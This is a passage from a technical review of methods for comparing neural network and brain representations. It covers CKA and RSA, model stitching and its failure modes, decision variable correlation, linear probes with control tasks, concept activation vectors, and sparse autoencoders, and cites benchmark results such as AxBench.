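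RSA and CKA scores therefore tend to rise and fall together. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people perceive scenes, found that alignment scores from the two measures correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. CKA gave relatively higher scores to a region of visual cortex that responds to objects and bodies, and lower scores to early visual areas. The paper attributes this to CKA's emphasis on a few dominant dimensions.

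RSA and CKA can agree less closely when researchers compare many models. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites a study by Soni and colleagues in which the two scores correlated at 0.64 across a collection of models. The theory holds that hard tasks have few solutions, so networks that solve them without superfluous units must become alike. RSA and CKA can hide this likeness because both change when a network contains extra copies of a feature. Yamins and Nayebi prove that once this redundancy is removed, the two measures' shortfalls from a perfect score stay roughly proportional when the match is nearly perfect, provided that both respond to the same changes. The scores can diverge when the match is worse, because each measure discards a different part of the table.

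Uneven sampling has the same effect as extra copies. In many brain areas, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, and an electrode array covers only a small patch. If one laboratory's array picks up nine neurons that respond to animals for every one that responds to flight, and another's picks up the opposite mixture from the same region, the CKA between the two recordings is again 18/82. This is because nine equal units add as much to the inner products as one unit three times as strong. For a ratio of M neurons to one, Yamins and Nayebi give the score as 2M/(M² + 1), which approaches zero as M grows. Recording more neurons from the same patch reduces noise but does not correct this bias.

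Such reweighting also shifts RSA, though not necessarily by the same amount. Yamins and Nayebi name it as one possible reason for the imperfect correlation that Soni and colleagues found. The other possibility is that the models really differ in their redundant features. In either case, a regression from a complete model to the recorded neurons can remain perfect. Yamins and Nayebi propose correcting RSA and CKA by counting each distinct feature once, whatever its strength or number of copies. This correction requires researchers to know which features are distinct, and it cannot restore a feature that no electrode recorded.

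### Irrelevant activity and outlying stimuli

A network can also lower its CKA score with another network while still solving the task the same way. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) identified this problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. To train networks that solved a task in a new way, they penalized each new network for resembling an earlier one. If the penalty were based on CKA, the new network could keep the old solution unchanged in a few dimensions and fill the rest with activity unrelated to the task.

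Qian and Pehlevan calculated how low CKA can fall when a new network fully preserves an old network's representation. Suppose the old representation has k dimensions, and the new network copies it exactly but adds strong random noise in many other dimensions. With P stimuli, CKA falls to at most about √(k/P). For two features and 800 stimuli, this bound is 0.05, even though a linear regression from the new network recovers the old representation perfectly. They therefore based their penalty on that regression instead.

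The derivation assumes extreme conditions, but the direction of the effect matters for comparisons with people. A model may represent the texture of a photograph, the position of the object and the typeface of a caption, none of which affects how similar a person judges two animals to be. All of these features lower the CKA score. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a human concept, particularly if the model was trained for many tasks at once.

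A few unusual stimuli can also distort the score. In 2022, Davari and colleagues showed that moving a subset of the points in a representation can change CKA almost at will while the network's behaviour stays the same. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) reviews this criticism, but mainly studies a debiased version of CKA, which removes agreement due to chance and ranges from −1 to 1.

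A few extreme activations can change CKA a lot, even when they don't affect a network's behavior. Suppose the first network in the example is shown 100 pictures, 25 of each kind, and is given a third unit whose activation is 20 for four pictures, one of each kind, and zero for the rest. If later layers give this unit a weight of zero, the network behaves exactly as before. But the CKA between the original and altered networks is only 0.51, because inner products grow with the square of the distance from the average, and the four pictures are now very far from it. Adding the same unit to both networks in the example raises their CKA from 0.22 to 0.80, although they agree no better than before on the other 96 pictures. RSA on ranks is less vulnerable because only 384 of the 4,950 distances in each network change, and however much a distance grows, it can only move to the top of the ranking.

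Researchers can check whether a few unusual stimuli account for a high score by plotting the points, or by removing a few stimuli at a time and seeing whether the score changes much. Comparisons with human similarity data need the same check, since two or three odd items in a set of animal photographs may be the only reason the score is high.

### Testing the measures against one another

Researchers have begun to test the measures themselves. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark by Klabunde and others, runs 24 measures through six tests on graph, language and image models. This range matters because a measure that works in one setting can fail in another. CCA, for example, failed on image classifiers but passed on Transformers.

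Simulated brain data offer another check, because the researchers know which model produced them. According to Murphy and colleagues, a 2023 study by Han and colleagues found that linear CKA could identify the right model reasonably well, but only under unrealistically favourable conditions.

Bo and colleagues found in 2024 that RSA and CKA were better than regression at predicting whether two networks behave alike. Yamins and Nayebi predict the reverse for networks that perform well, because regression ignores differences in strength and number of copies that don't affect the output. They attribute the earlier result to the many poorly performing networks with random, untrained filters in the comparison. This explanation is reasonable, but they say their prediction still needs testing.

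*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives a theoretical link between similarity scores and what a linear decoder could read from each network. Every stimulus is assigned a random target value, and one decoder per network is trained to predict those values. The similarity between the two decoders' predictions, averaged over all possible targets, equals one of several familiar similarity measures, depending only on how heavily large decoder weights are penalized. With no penalty, a decoder can amplify a faint feature without limit, and the average behaves like CCA. A heavy penalty makes the decoder rely on the strongest features, as linear CKA does. Kornblith and colleagues had already found that adding such a penalty to CCA moves it towards linear regression and linear CKA.

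This gives CKA a concrete meaning, but the average covers every possible way of assigning values to the stimuli. In the example, one assignment separates the robin and the lorry from the penguin and the plane, a grouping that people have no word for. Human concepts make up a tiny fraction of the possible assignments, so two systems can agree well on average while disagreeing on a concept such as "bird". Harvey and colleagues suggest that future work could change the distribution of targets. If it favoured distinctions that people draw, the score would test shared concepts more directly.

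*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses information instead of geometry, defining two representations as similar when each contains all the information about the input that the other does. The two networks in the example are identical by this definition, which seems right. But Kornblith and colleagues had objected in 2019 to using information alone, because some networks are built so that every step can be reversed. Each layer of such a network contains everything that was in the input, so a definition based only on information would count the raw pixels of a photograph as equivalent to the network's last layer.

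## Model stitching

Model stitching uses a simple map to feed one network's representation into another network, then tests whether the second network still gives the right answers. No simple map can turn a photograph's raw pixels into the activations of a classifier's last layer, so stitching does not treat the pixels and the activations as equivalent. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) to find out whether different image representations capture the same information.

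### Joining two networks

Researchers take two trained networks, a sender and a receiver. They keep the early layers of the sender and the late layers of the receiver, freeze both parts so that training cannot change them, and insert a small map T between them. For a stimulus x, the joined network computes

h(x) = R(T(S(x))),

where S stands for the sender's early layers and R for the receiver's late layers. Researchers train only T, then compare the joined network's accuracy on new stimuli with that of the complete receiver. If the receiver is right on 90% of the stimuli and the joined network on 87%, the relative accuracy is 0.97.

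The map is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. In many image networks, a layer has a set of units at every position of a grid laid over the picture, and T applies the same weights at each position. With 64 units at each position of a 7 × 7 grid, T has 4,160 adjustable numbers, while an affine map between all 3,136 activations would have almost ten million.

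The map has to be weak because a powerful one could recognise the objects by itself, and success would then not tell us anything about the sending network. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, checked for this by repeating their experiments with untrained networks. Accuracy stayed low except in some cases where the networks were joined near the input or the output, so the map had little to undo or add.

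Even a weak map can remove large differences in geometry. The two networks in the earlier CKA example scored only 0.22, but T only has to rescale two units to give the receiver's late layers exactly the activations they normally get. If small changes in activations cannot cause abrupt changes in the receiver's output, a close geometric match limits the error that stitching adds. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) derives an upper limit on this error using kernel alignment, the uncentered form of CKA.

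Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak revived the method in 2021. According to Insulla and colleagues, they used it to argue that good models have similar representations even when one has learned from labelled images and the other from unlabelled ones. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) report in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that Bansal and colleagues also expected stitching to fail between networks with very different internal representations. Later work has mostly tested that expectation.

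Bansal and colleagues joined layers at the same depth. Hernandez and colleagues also joined layers at different depths, using all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small image classifiers. They found that a sender layer fitted every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, however far apart the two were, although they had expected it to fit only one or two near its own depth. One possible explanation is that networks gradually discard detail until little but the class remains, so T only has to pass on the class. The other is that T produces activations that are unlike any the receiver normally has but still lead to the right label. The researchers' numerical test could not confirm this second explanation.

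### Training the map on labels or on activations

The answer depends on how researchers train the map. In task loss matching, the usual method, they adjust T to make the joined network give the correct labels, minimising the average of L(R(T(S(x))), y), where y is the correct label and L is a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. In direct matching, they ignore the labels and adjust T to reproduce the receiver's activations for the same stimulus, minimising the average size of T(S(x)) − E(x), where E is the receiver's early layers.

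Suppose one of the receiver's units is always 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and values further from 0 make the receiver's answer more confident. Task loss matching rewards confident correct answers, so it may lead T to produce 10 and −10, which the receiver itself never produces. Direct matching penalises these values because they differ from the receiver's own by 9.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two methods on ten residual networks and ten Transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. A layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer in the same position in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each method found the right layer.

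| Method | Same network, residual | Same network, Transformer | Different networks, residual | Different networks, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

With task loss matching, three quarters of the Transformer layers counted as less similar to themselves than to some other layer. Balogh and Jelasity started each map from the direct matching solution, which copies the activations when a layer is stitched to itself, but training on labels then moved the map away from this perfect match. Between different Transformers, neither kind of stitching did much better than guessing.

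Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate the activations produced by task loss matching from the receiver's own. This supports the explanation that Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm. Direct matching produced abnormal activations mainly where its accuracy was also low, so they did not make dissimilar representations appear to match. Its scores also agreed well with how accurately a simple classifier could predict the class from each representation in a separate test.

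Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed stitch under task loss matching as evidence that two layers differ, because the method is so permissive. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, since training may have failed to find a good map.

### Colour patches and random noise

Smith and colleagues asked whether networks that rely on entirely different properties of the input can be stitched together. They used coloured versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In one version, each digit from 0 to 9 has its own background colour, so a network can identify the digit from either its shape or the colour. They trained one network on digits with random background colours, which forced it to use shape. Other networks learned to classify the background colour, either behind random digits or with no digit.

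They then stitched the colour networks into the shape network, using the images in which colour and digit matched. The shape network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. Accuracy was 99.9% with either colour network as the sender, joined before the receiver's first main block. By the usual standard, the networks were fully compatible, even though the senders had learned colours and the receiver had learned shapes.

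A network trained on colour may still pass on some information about shape, which T could have used. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits and trained and tested T on plain patches of colour, assigning each colour to a digit class. The receiver had learned from grey digits and classified 99.0% of them correctly. At all five places where they tried the joint, the joined network reached 100% accuracy in putting the patches in the digit classes assigned to their colours.

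In the next experiment, Smith and colleagues replaced the sender network with random vectors. They drew ten, one per class, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and passed the copies through T into the shape network. The result also met the standard for full compatibility. They got similar results with larger networks. Some were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and one on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which forces a network to rely more on shape. The last column below gives the receiver's accuracy without stitching, which the joined network had to match.

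| Sender | Receiver | Earliest joint | Latest joint | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in 1,000 clusters | ImageNet classifier | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | Birdsong classifier | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet classifier | Classifier trained on altered textures | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Classifier trained on altered textures | ImageNet classifier | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

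Geometry explains these results. If a sender places each class in its own tight cluster, T only has to move each cluster to a spot that the receiver assigns to the right class. In 512 dimensions, an affine map can send up to 513 points to any positions, unless the points lie in a flatter arrangement, such as three on one line, so ten cluster centres are easy to place. This works whether the inputs cluster by shape, colour, song or chance. A successful stitch therefore shows only that the sender separates the classes in a form that T and the receiver's late layers can use. Smith and colleagues describe T and those layers together as a complex but fixed probe.

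They tested this explanation by spreading out the noise around each cluster centre. At one stitching point in a digit classifier, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% as the clusters grew wider. In another experiment, they cut a digit classifier in two and stitched it back together with every label moved up by one, so that "8" was the correct answer for a picture of a 7. When stitched at later layers, the network was as accurate as the original. If the same method worked for animals, stitching could match a sender's representation of robins to a receiver's representation of penguins.

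A weaker map does not solve the problem. Smith and colleagues added a penalty that kept most of T's weights small, and a colour network still stitched into a digit network with at least 99.9% accuracy. A stronger penalty prevented this at some joints, but it also prevented the colour network from being stitched to itself. A stitched network can also be more accurate than the receiver without the sender having the better representation, contrary to what some researchers had supposed. The network trained on plain patches improved the shape network, and the shape network improved the patch network from 68.6% to 98.5%, so by that test each would have a better representation than the other.

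Normally, both networks process the same stimuli and have learned the same task. The patch and noise experiments depart from this, so they show what a map can do but not how often ordinary comparisons mislead. The experiment with matching colours and digits is closer to normal use, because many real datasets contain such shortcuts, like the snow behind the wolves in the earlier example. Some stitches also fail, as in the last row of the table, although Smith and colleagues suspect that the sender's poor accuracy on its own task caused that failure.

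### Two proposed repairs

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching could also give high scores to networks that rely on different cues. They propose training the map on images that the sender does not distinguish from the originals.

Suppose a sender recognises birds by the sky behind them and a receiver recognises them by shape. Researchers start from random pixels and adjust them until the sender's early layers respond almost exactly as they do to a photograph of a robin. The resulting image may be blue with no bird in it. They then train T to map the sender's activations for this image to the receiver's response to the same image. Because the sender's activations are nearly the same as for the real robin, T learns to map the sender's activations for a robin to the receiver's response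 to an empty sky. The joined network will then disagree with the receiver on real photographs. If both networks relied on shape, the adjusted image would have to keep the robin's shape, and T would also work on real photographs.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a receiver trained on CIFAR-10 and four senders: the receiver itself, a copy trained from a different random start, a network first trained without labels, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. They measured how closely the joined network's predictions agreed with the receiver's. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four senders. With the adjusted images, agreement fell more sharply from each sender to the next, and for the pixel network it quickly dropped to chance. This worked only when the map learned from the receiver's responses. When it learned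 from the correct labels, the pixel network still scored highly, because an adjusted image keeps the label of the original.

The method also made the map much less likely to use cues that neither network had learned. When Athanasiadis and colleagues added pixels that revealed the class, but only at the stitching stage, ordinary stitching used them, while the new method made little use of them. In some Transformers, the effect remained when the map learned from the receiver's final predictions.

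This is the more substantial fix, because it tests what a network ignores as well as what it distinguishes. It could not be applied to the random noise, because the noise has no sender whose responses an image could reproduce. But a low score is hard to interpret, because the adjusted images start as noise and may look nothing like photographs. Two networks could respond differently to these images and still agree on every picture a person would show them. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that no independent standard exists to confirm which score is right, and they tested only image classifiers.

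The other proposal is to require stitching in both directions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* computes the relative accuracy in each direction and takes the lower value. It argues that a successful stitch in one direction shows only that the sender contains what the receiver needs for the task, and the sender may contain much more. In 12,459 comparisons between layers, the two directions often gave different results.

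This requirement removes the matches between distant layers that Hernandez and colleagues found, because their stitches worked from late layers to early ones but not the other way round. An unlimited map could always stitch early layers to late ones by computing what the missing layers compute, which an affine map cannot do. Taking the lower score guards against one-way matches with either kind of map.

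Model stitching does not separate colour from shape. Smith and colleagues stitched the colour network into the shape network and got 99.9% accuracy, against 97.8% for the shape network alone. In the other direction, the stitched network and the colour network alone both reached 100%. The lower of the two relative accuracies is therefore 1.00, a perfect two-way score. This is correct by the paper's definition, because where colour and digit always match, both networks contain everything needed to predict the label.

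A finer task could expose the difference. The paper proves that if two representations are equivalent for a detailed task, they are also equivalent for any coarser task derived from it, but the reverse does not always hold. In tests on photographs sorted into 100 classes and 20 broader groups, networks almost always looked more similar on the broader groups. Researchers who want to know whether two networks share the concept "bird" could therefore stitch them on a task that distinguishes species and backgrounds, not just birds from other things.

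### Substitutes for stitching a person

Researchers can put brain recordings in the sender's place, but they cannot stitch a network to a person the way they stitch two networks together, because they can neither read out all the activity in a person's brain nor replace it with a network's activations. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) replaced a layer's activations with brain activity and checked whether the network could still recognise the object. They argue that ordinary matches between brain regions and layers may reflect shared activity that plays no part in recognition.

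Researchers had often matched early visual areas with early layers and later areas with later layers. In three datasets, Sexton and Love instead found that every region along the ventral visual stream, the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, best matched the later layers. They conclude that even the early areas carry information about object categories, possibly sent back from later ones. But the method could explain some of this preference. Smith and colleagues also found that random noise drove an ImageNet classifier only when they inserted it beyond the first two joints, so a signal that carries the category and little else may fit late layers best. The test also works in only one direction. It shares the weakness of other stitching, because brain activity that separates the categories for any reason could succeed.

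Decision variable correlation avoids that weakness by looking at differences within a category. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) developed this version in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. For each pair of categories, such as birds and planes, they find the direction in each system's representations that best separates the categories. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how strongly the representation indicates one category over the other. They then correlate the two systems' decision variables across the images within each category and average the results over all pairs.

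Suppose a robin, a sparrow, a penguin and an ostrich score 5, 4, 2 and 1 in a brain, and 1, 2, 4 and 5 in a model, while every plane scores below zero in both. Both systems classify all the birds correctly, but the correlation among the birds is −1, because the clearest birds for one are the least clear for the other. Random clusters would give a correlation near zero, since their noise is unrelated to the images.

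Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation between two systems. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each system's units into halves and divide the correlation between the systems by the correlation between the halves. If the systems correlate at 0.3 and each system's halves correlate at 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5.

Qian and colleagues applied the method to recordings from two macaque monkeys viewing 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. The two monkeys' decision variables correlated with each other at 0.57. The average correlation between a monkey and one of 43 ImageNet classifiers was 0.29, and more accurate classifiers tended to match the monkeys less well (a correlation of −0.70). Models trained on larger datasets averaged 0.24. The estimate of 0.57 is uncertain because it comes from 100 neurons in each of two animals, and Qian and colleagues warn against generalizing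 the results to people. The method also assumes that the brain uses the best linear readout to distinguish categories, and this can't be confirmed from recordings of passive viewing.

Sebastian and Geisler's older version of the method, from 2018, could be used with people because it estimates the correlation from choices between two options and needs no brain recordings. It has an advantage over the more common practice of counting how often a person and a model make the same errors, because the usual index of shared errors, Cohen's kappa, depends on how accurate each of them is. Qian and colleagues show that if the two accuracies differ by d, kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). For a gap of 30 percentage points, the limit is 0.45, however similar the decision variables are. A difference in accuracy may therefore explain part of the apparent mismatch in earlier studies that compared people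 and models on distorted pictures.

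## Concept probes

A probe is a simple classifier that tests a model's activations for one named concept at a time. The directions that Qian and colleagues used to separate birds from planes work much the same way. Probing requires only one network and a set of labelled examples, with no similarity ratings or brain recordings.

### Training a linear probe

To train a probe for "bird", researchers run the model on photographs with and without birds. They record one layer's activations h for each photograph and label it 1 for a bird or 0 for anything else. A linear probe has one weight per unit, which together form a vector w, and a constant b. It turns the activations into a probability,

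p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the model stays fixed. Suppose a layer has two units and training ends with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A robin with activations (1.5, 0.5) then has a score w·h + b of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. A plane with activations (0.5, 2) has a score of −2 and a probability of 0.12. The boundary lies where the score is zero, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the birds. A simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activations of the non-birds from those of the birds and uses the result as w.

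Researchers score the probe on examples it did not see in training. Accuracy is the share it classifies correctly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) instead uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For example, a probe for birds might score a robin 1.5, a bat 0.3, a penguin −0.5 and a plane −2. With the boundary at zero, the probe gets the bat and the penguin wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. But three of the four pairs of a bird and a non-bird are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

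### Concept activation vectors

A good score shows that the activations contain information about the concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) added a way to measure whether the concept also affects the model's output. They trained a linear classifier to separate photographs of a concept, such as stripes, from random photographs. The vector that points across the boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.

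The next step is to calculate how fast the model's score s for a class, such as "zebra", changes as the activations move along v, the direction for stripes. This rate is the directional derivative ∇s·v, where ∇s lists how much s rises per unit of each activation. If ∇s is (2, −1) for one photograph and v is (0.8, 0.6), the derivative is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so a step of 0.1 towards stripes raises the zebra score by about 0.1. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra photographs for which the derivative is positive.

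Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a high score for the effect of dots on "zebra".

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. Four networks were trained on versions of these photographs with different shares of wrong captions. When the captions were removed, accuracy fell in the networks that had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

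The TCAV score counts only the direction of the effect. A concept that raises the output slightly in every photograph scores 1, the same as one that raises it a lot. The derivative also describes only a very small step, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the concept disappeared.

### What high accuracy can hide

A linear probe can fit its training examples perfectly even if the model does not represent the concept. A probe on 512 units can fit almost any labelling of 513 photographs, even a random one, and half of all possible labellings of 1,026 photographs. Testing on new photographs reveals the problem, because a probe trained on random labels would be right only about half the time.

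Testing a probe on new examples is a weaker safeguard against memorisation when they share parts with the old ones, as sentences share words. A probe for parts of speech could learn to recognise individual words and memorise each one's usual tag, then do well on new sentences that contain the same words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise this way. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 that the real task used. If "robin" was assigned a verb tag, every "robin" counted as a verb. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

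Researchers tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. Some probes had their own hidden layer, which allowed them to learn curved boundaries.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
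| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes looked equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on random tags, so its accuracy is poor evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to identify.

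Other researchers dispute whether the control task is a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This gap would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone, since the representation may help too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that conveys the labels to someone who already has the representations. The message is longer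 if the probe needs many examples or a complicated rule.

### Correlates that survive a fair test

Researchers cannot detect a confound, a property that varies with the concept, by testing a probe on new examples from the same collection or by using a control task. Suppose they train a "bird" probe on 1,000 photographs of birds, 950 of them species that fly, and 1,000 other photographs, 50 of them of bats and planes. A probe that detects only flight would be right on 95% of these photographs and on 95% of new photographs from the same collection, which have the same imbalance. It would get every answer wrong on a test set of penguins, ostriches, bats and planes.

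The probe's selectivity could also be high, because the model does represent flight and does not represent random labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, since selectivity can't distinguish that property from something that usually accompanies it.

Such confounds occur in practice. One of the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected contained text by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature in a language model separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A linear probe trained on the same data also responded most strongly to punctuation. Concept activation vectors have the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues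 trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, so the vector had probably picked up suits and ties.

Researchers can test for a confound they suspect by holding it constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning can restore a correct answer. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe might have learned only how early a state occurred. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. Each of the 50 real probes had a higher AUC than its control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. For a "bird" probe, the equivalent would be to compare flying birds only with bats and planes, and flightless birds only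 with other things that do not fly. This would rule out flight as the explanation for the probe's success, but not confounds that nobody has thought of.

### Present in the activations or used by the model

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. A layer may carry the colour of a bird's background simply because no later step had a reason to remove it. To find out whether the model uses a concept, researchers change the activations and observe its behaviour. They can add a multiple of the concept's direction, which is called steering, or erase the concept by removing whatever lies along that direction. For a direction w, erasure replaces h with

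h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from the representations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its predictions of missing words. High probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the model used it for these predictions.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detection and steering on a larger scale. It used two of Google's Gemma 2 language models, with two layers of each and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, another language model wrote texts that contained it, and each method learned from 144 labelled examples. The detection test measured how well each method recognised the concept in new texts. In the steering test, the researchers added each direction to the activations while the model followed an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave the response three ratings from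 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

The linear probe had an average AUC of 0.940 in detection but scored only 0.098 out of 2 in steering. Difference in means detected the concepts about equally well, with an AUC of 0.942, and scored 0.239 in steering. Instructing the model to include the concept scored 0.894 in steering.

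A direction that is good for detecting a concept can be bad for producing it, because detection also involves cancelling noise. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) mentions this problem, which researchers had described for brain imaging in 2014. Suppose one unit carries a bird signal s plus noise n, and a second unit carries only n. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so its direction w is (1, −1), and it detects birds perfectly. But birds differ from other things only on the first unit, while adding (1, −1) to a plane's activations also lowers the second. With enough examples for the noise to average out, difference in means gives (1, 0), which is worse for detecting birds because it leaves the noise in, but better for imitating them.

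Erasure can fail for the same reason. Removing the direction (1, −1) changes the activations from (s + n, n) to (s/2 + n, s/2 + n). The original probe no longer works, but each unit now carries half of the bird signal, and a new probe could still detect it. Researchers can train new probes and repeat the erasure until no linear probe does better than guessing.

If the model then behaves as before, it did not need linearly readable information about birds in that layer for that task. It may still have used information in a non-linear form or from another part of the network, and a different task might have depended on what that layer held. A failed attempt to steer shows even less. The models in *AxBench* could usually write about a concept when asked, so the low steering scores don't mean they lacked the concepts.

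Researchers also need a comparison to interpret a change in behaviour, because any large enough disturbance can damage a model. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions. Researchers can check whether a random direction of the same size has the same effect. Confounds remain even after this check, because erasing the concept of flight would also make a model worse at recognising robins.

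### Learning features without labels

Probes need labels from the start. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from unlabelled activations, and people or language models name them afterwards. It first converts an activation vector x into a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths. Training minimises

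‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features),

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the price of each active feature. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, researchers hope that each will correspond to one recognisable concept. Jørgensen and Hansen used dictionaries of about 131,000 features, of which roughly ten were active at once. They view such a dictionary as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown.

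Researchers usually label a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate it most strongly and asking for a description. Kantamneni and colleagues found that some of these descriptions were wrong or too broad. One feature detected texts about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description referred to the names of researchers. Another, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A person's concept of a living room does not depend on language, so the feature was narrower than its description.

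Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether these features make better probes. For each of their 113 datasets, they selected up to 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations. They chose the method using validation data, to avoid favouring whichever did best on the test data by chance, first with the sparse autoencoder probes among the options and then without them. Including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. The probes also brought no overall benefit when examples were few or one class was rare, and they did worse than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong.

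The comparison depended heavily on how strong the ordinary probes were. When both kinds of probe used only the end of each text, autoencoder probes did better on 2.2% of the datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, they did better on 19.6% when only they could use the whole text, and on 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use it too. The autoencoder did better in one case, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels, and on those sentences a single autoencoder feature matched the vote much more closely than an ordinary probe did.

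*AxBench* included sparse autoencoders in both of its tests. The table shows averages over the two models and their layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |
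| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Much of the autoencoder's weakness in detection came from choosing features by name. Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead raised its AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. However, a classifier that only counted words, without access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. Most of what the probes achieved was therefore possible from vocabulary alone, so the detection test provides little evidence about whether the models have the underlying concepts.

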